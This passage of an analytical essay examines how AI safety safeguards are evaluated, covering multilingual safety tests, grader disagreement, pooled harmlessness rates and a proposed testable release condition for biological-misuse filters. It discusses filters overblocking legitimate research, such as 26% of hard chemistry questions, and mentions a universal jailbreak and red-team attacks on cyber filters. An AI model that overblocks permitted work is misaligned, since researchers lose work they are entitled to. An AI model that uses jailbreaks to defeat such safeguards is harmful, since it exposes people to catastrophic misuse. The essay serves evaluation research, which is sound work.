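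The broadest government test is more reassuring about ordinary harms. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how public bodies from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages on topics such as privacy, crime and intellectual property. On average, native speakers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English.

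On privacy, English answers were acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The widest gap in the exercise may have been between the two models, whose results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest category, with about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model.

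*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer advantage for English in a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but gave 35 to the same prompts in five other languages, a rate of 9.3%. By the rule of three, the true English rate could be as high as 4%. Each of the other languages had between 5 and 8 unsafe answers. A paired significance test against English gives a p-value of 0.06 for a language with 5 unsafe answers and 0.008 for one with 8. The overall pattern is convincing, but the test is too small to rank the languages.

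Another AI model graded those answers, and the accuracy of such graders also varies by language. When Vij and colleagues compared an automated grader with their human judges, the two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In Japanese, its disagreement with the human judges was larger than the gaps the exercise was meant to measure. A tester who relied on the grader alone might report that a system was equally safe in two languages when the grader had missed more failures in one of them.

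Pooling can also hide a gap. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1, without the extra production filters, responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, six languages could be at 96% and the seventh below 87%. The overall figure applies to developers who connect to the model directly, with no instructions from Anthropic in the prompt. On Anthropic's own chat service, which adds safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%. The share of harmful responses was therefore about eleven times as high for direct access, so "all users" has to cover products as well as languages.

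### A condition that someone could test

The following version covers biological misuse only. The numbers are illustrative.

1. An outside tester, whom the developer does not choose, writes down what counts as a harmful request and what counts as a legitimate one. Honest dual-use research is legitimate. Nobody may change the definitions until the test is over.
2. In each of ten named languages, and in every product that offers the model, the safeguards must stop at least 95% of harmful test requests. The tester must show this with 95% confidence.
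3. They may block no more than 0.5% of legitimate requests in each language, and no more than 2% of those from students, doctors or research biologists, taken separately.
4. Outside specialists spend a fixed number of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. If they succeed by a standard written beforehand, the developer must fix the weakness and repeat the test before release.
5. If the limits conflict, detection comes first. The developer may then release the model with a filter that breaks the limits in item 3, provided that a weaker model answers the blocked requests and that the affected professionals get another route to the model within six months.
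6. The tester publishes the results for every language, product and group.
7. Approval lasts six months and ends sooner if the developer changes the model or the filter.

Item 5 departs from the invented promise. Read literally, "not until safeguards work reliably for all users" would have kept Fable 5 from everybody because its filter worked badly for biologists. That would have been levelling down, since mathematicians and programmers would have lost weeks or months of use without any gain for biologists. The six-month deadline keeps some pressure on the developer to serve biologists too.

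Existing methods are enough for item 2. The safeguards pass in a language if they miss no more than 20 of 600 harmful test requests. A filter with a true catch rate of 97% has about a 73% chance of passing in one language but only about a 5% chance of passing in all ten. At 98%, the chance of passing in all ten is about 90%. The full test would need 6,000 requests, roughly the number of prompts translated for the government exercise.

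### Lessons that carry over

Before making a promise, a developer should check that all the promise's requirements can be met together. The 2025 filter blocked 26% of hard chemistry questions, so items 2 and 3 could hardly both have held for research scientists. Anthropic's remedy was to offer a more permissive version of the same model to people it has checked. In 2025, it was already exempting some users after manually examining their organisation's legitimacy, their information security and their compliance with its policies. By November 2026, organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity could apply for the less restricted Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

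This amounts to setting a separate match threshold for each group. It avoids the legal objection to thresholds based on race or sex, and vetting gives the developer information about users that their requests lack. But it creates new inequalities. In September the Mythos 5.1 programme was open only to a set of American organisations, and a biologist with no institutional affiliation may struggle to prove she is legitimate.

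The condition also has to state the tolerance and the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel biological weapons, and it kept the existing safeguards. Both decisions may have been right, but an outsider can't tell how much doubt would have triggered stronger measures.

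Anthropic ranked the errors clearly when it launched Fable 5. It accepted many false positives because the misuse of biology could be catastrophic, and said so. But it set no limit on how long biologists would have to wait. In June it promised only to reduce false positives "as quickly as we can".

Separating the tester from the developer matters here for the same reason as in policing. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, and the reductions of 85% and 60% come from its own tests of its safeguards. It also hired outside testers to attack the cyber filters. Their results are better evidence, but contractors who want more work have a reason not to be too harsh.

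A developer can also estimate the lost usefulness in hours of users' time. Suppose each false alarm wastes ten minutes. The 50,000 false alarms in the example then waste about 8,300 hours, or 9 hours for each harmful request blocked. Among biologists, the same filter wastes 88 hours for each harmful request blocked. Stopping a serious attempt at a weapon is worth far more than 88 hours of research, but most harmful requests are not serious attempts. A narrower filter that stops the worst of them may be the better choice. Anthropic stated a similar aim in 2025, when TIME reported that it wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses.

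### Where the comparison with face recognition fails

Most frontier deployment conditions require a model's total risk to be below a ceiling. They don't compare groups, so the parity theorems don't rule out meeting them. The theorems matter only if the developer also promises to treat groups of users equally, as in the invented example.

The harm is also too rare to count, unlike false alerts, which the police can measure by having volunteers walk past a camera. By the rule for zero results, showing from experience alone that the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 years without one. Developers therefore measure substitutes, such as how many harmful requests a filter stops or how much a model helps a novice in a trial. A filter can stop most harmful requests while the risk stays high, because the few it misses may come from the most capable attackers.

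Attackers learn to get around a filter, so its detection rate is less stable than the error rate in a face recognition test, where volunteers behave much the same whatever the software does. The 95% detection rate in the example describes people who haven't studied the filter. If someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many topics, detection could collapse for everyone who uses that method. According to TIME, Anthropic's bounty programme had found one such jailbreak by May 2025, which the company then patched.

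Testers can measure resistance to attack, but the result depends on how hard they try. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts "high-risk" vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as good as those from a model without safeguards. A similar definition would suit item 4. For Fable 5.1's cyber filters, Anthropic's system card reports that one firm found no universal jailbreak in about 74 hours of attacks, and that another firm's automated attacker got nothing useful from 100 harmful queries. That second result is compatible with a success rate of up to 3% for that attacker, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

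NIST tests face recognition software on material that developers never see and publishes results for each named product. Nobody tests frontier AI safeguards this way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) reports that the network of government AI institutes has published three joint exercises, and that the United States did not take part in the last one, in July 2025. In the multilingual exercise, the participants kept the two models' individual results anonymous and put the test prompts online, where any developer could train on them. Buyers can look up how Idemia's face recognition software compares with NEC's, but they have no equivalent table for the safeguards of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

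### Flexible judgement or fixed rules

Anthropic argues in its system card that the way it assesses risk "must evolve as new evidence emerges". There are good reasons for this. Tests quickly become outdated. Anthropic dropped one hacking benchmark because models had become too good at it for the scores to be informative, and judged a test of political manipulation inconclusive for a similar reason. A rule that had fixed those tests in 2025 would now require developers to collect meaningless numbers. Rules can also preserve mistakes about what is dangerous. If a law had classed every search for software vulnerabilities as harmful, defenders would have had to wait for an amendment before Fable 5.1 could help them.

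Fixed rules also protect against lopsided feedback, because a developer hears far more about false alarms than about misses. Users complain when a filter blocks their work, and some of them leave. A miss usually goes unnoticed, because the person who got the dangerous answer has no reason to report it. Anthropic presented its September changes to the safeguards partly as a response to customers' feedback. Complaints from British police forces likewise led to the reversal of the higher match threshold of 2024. Decisions made in response to complaints will tend to drift towards fewer false alarms even if everyone involved is honest, and outsiders can't detect the drift if the definitions change along with the results.

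There is a stronger case for fixing the procedure than for fixing the tests. A developer can commit for years to an outside tester, a ranking of errors, a burden of proof and publication of the results, because new evidence about models rarely gives a reason to change them. The test questions and the definition of harm do need revision, but changes can wait for the next model, and the tester can run the old and new safeguards on the same requests under both sets of definitions. If the cyber filters had been compared this way, readers would know how much of the 60% reduction came from a better classifier and how much from permitting more.
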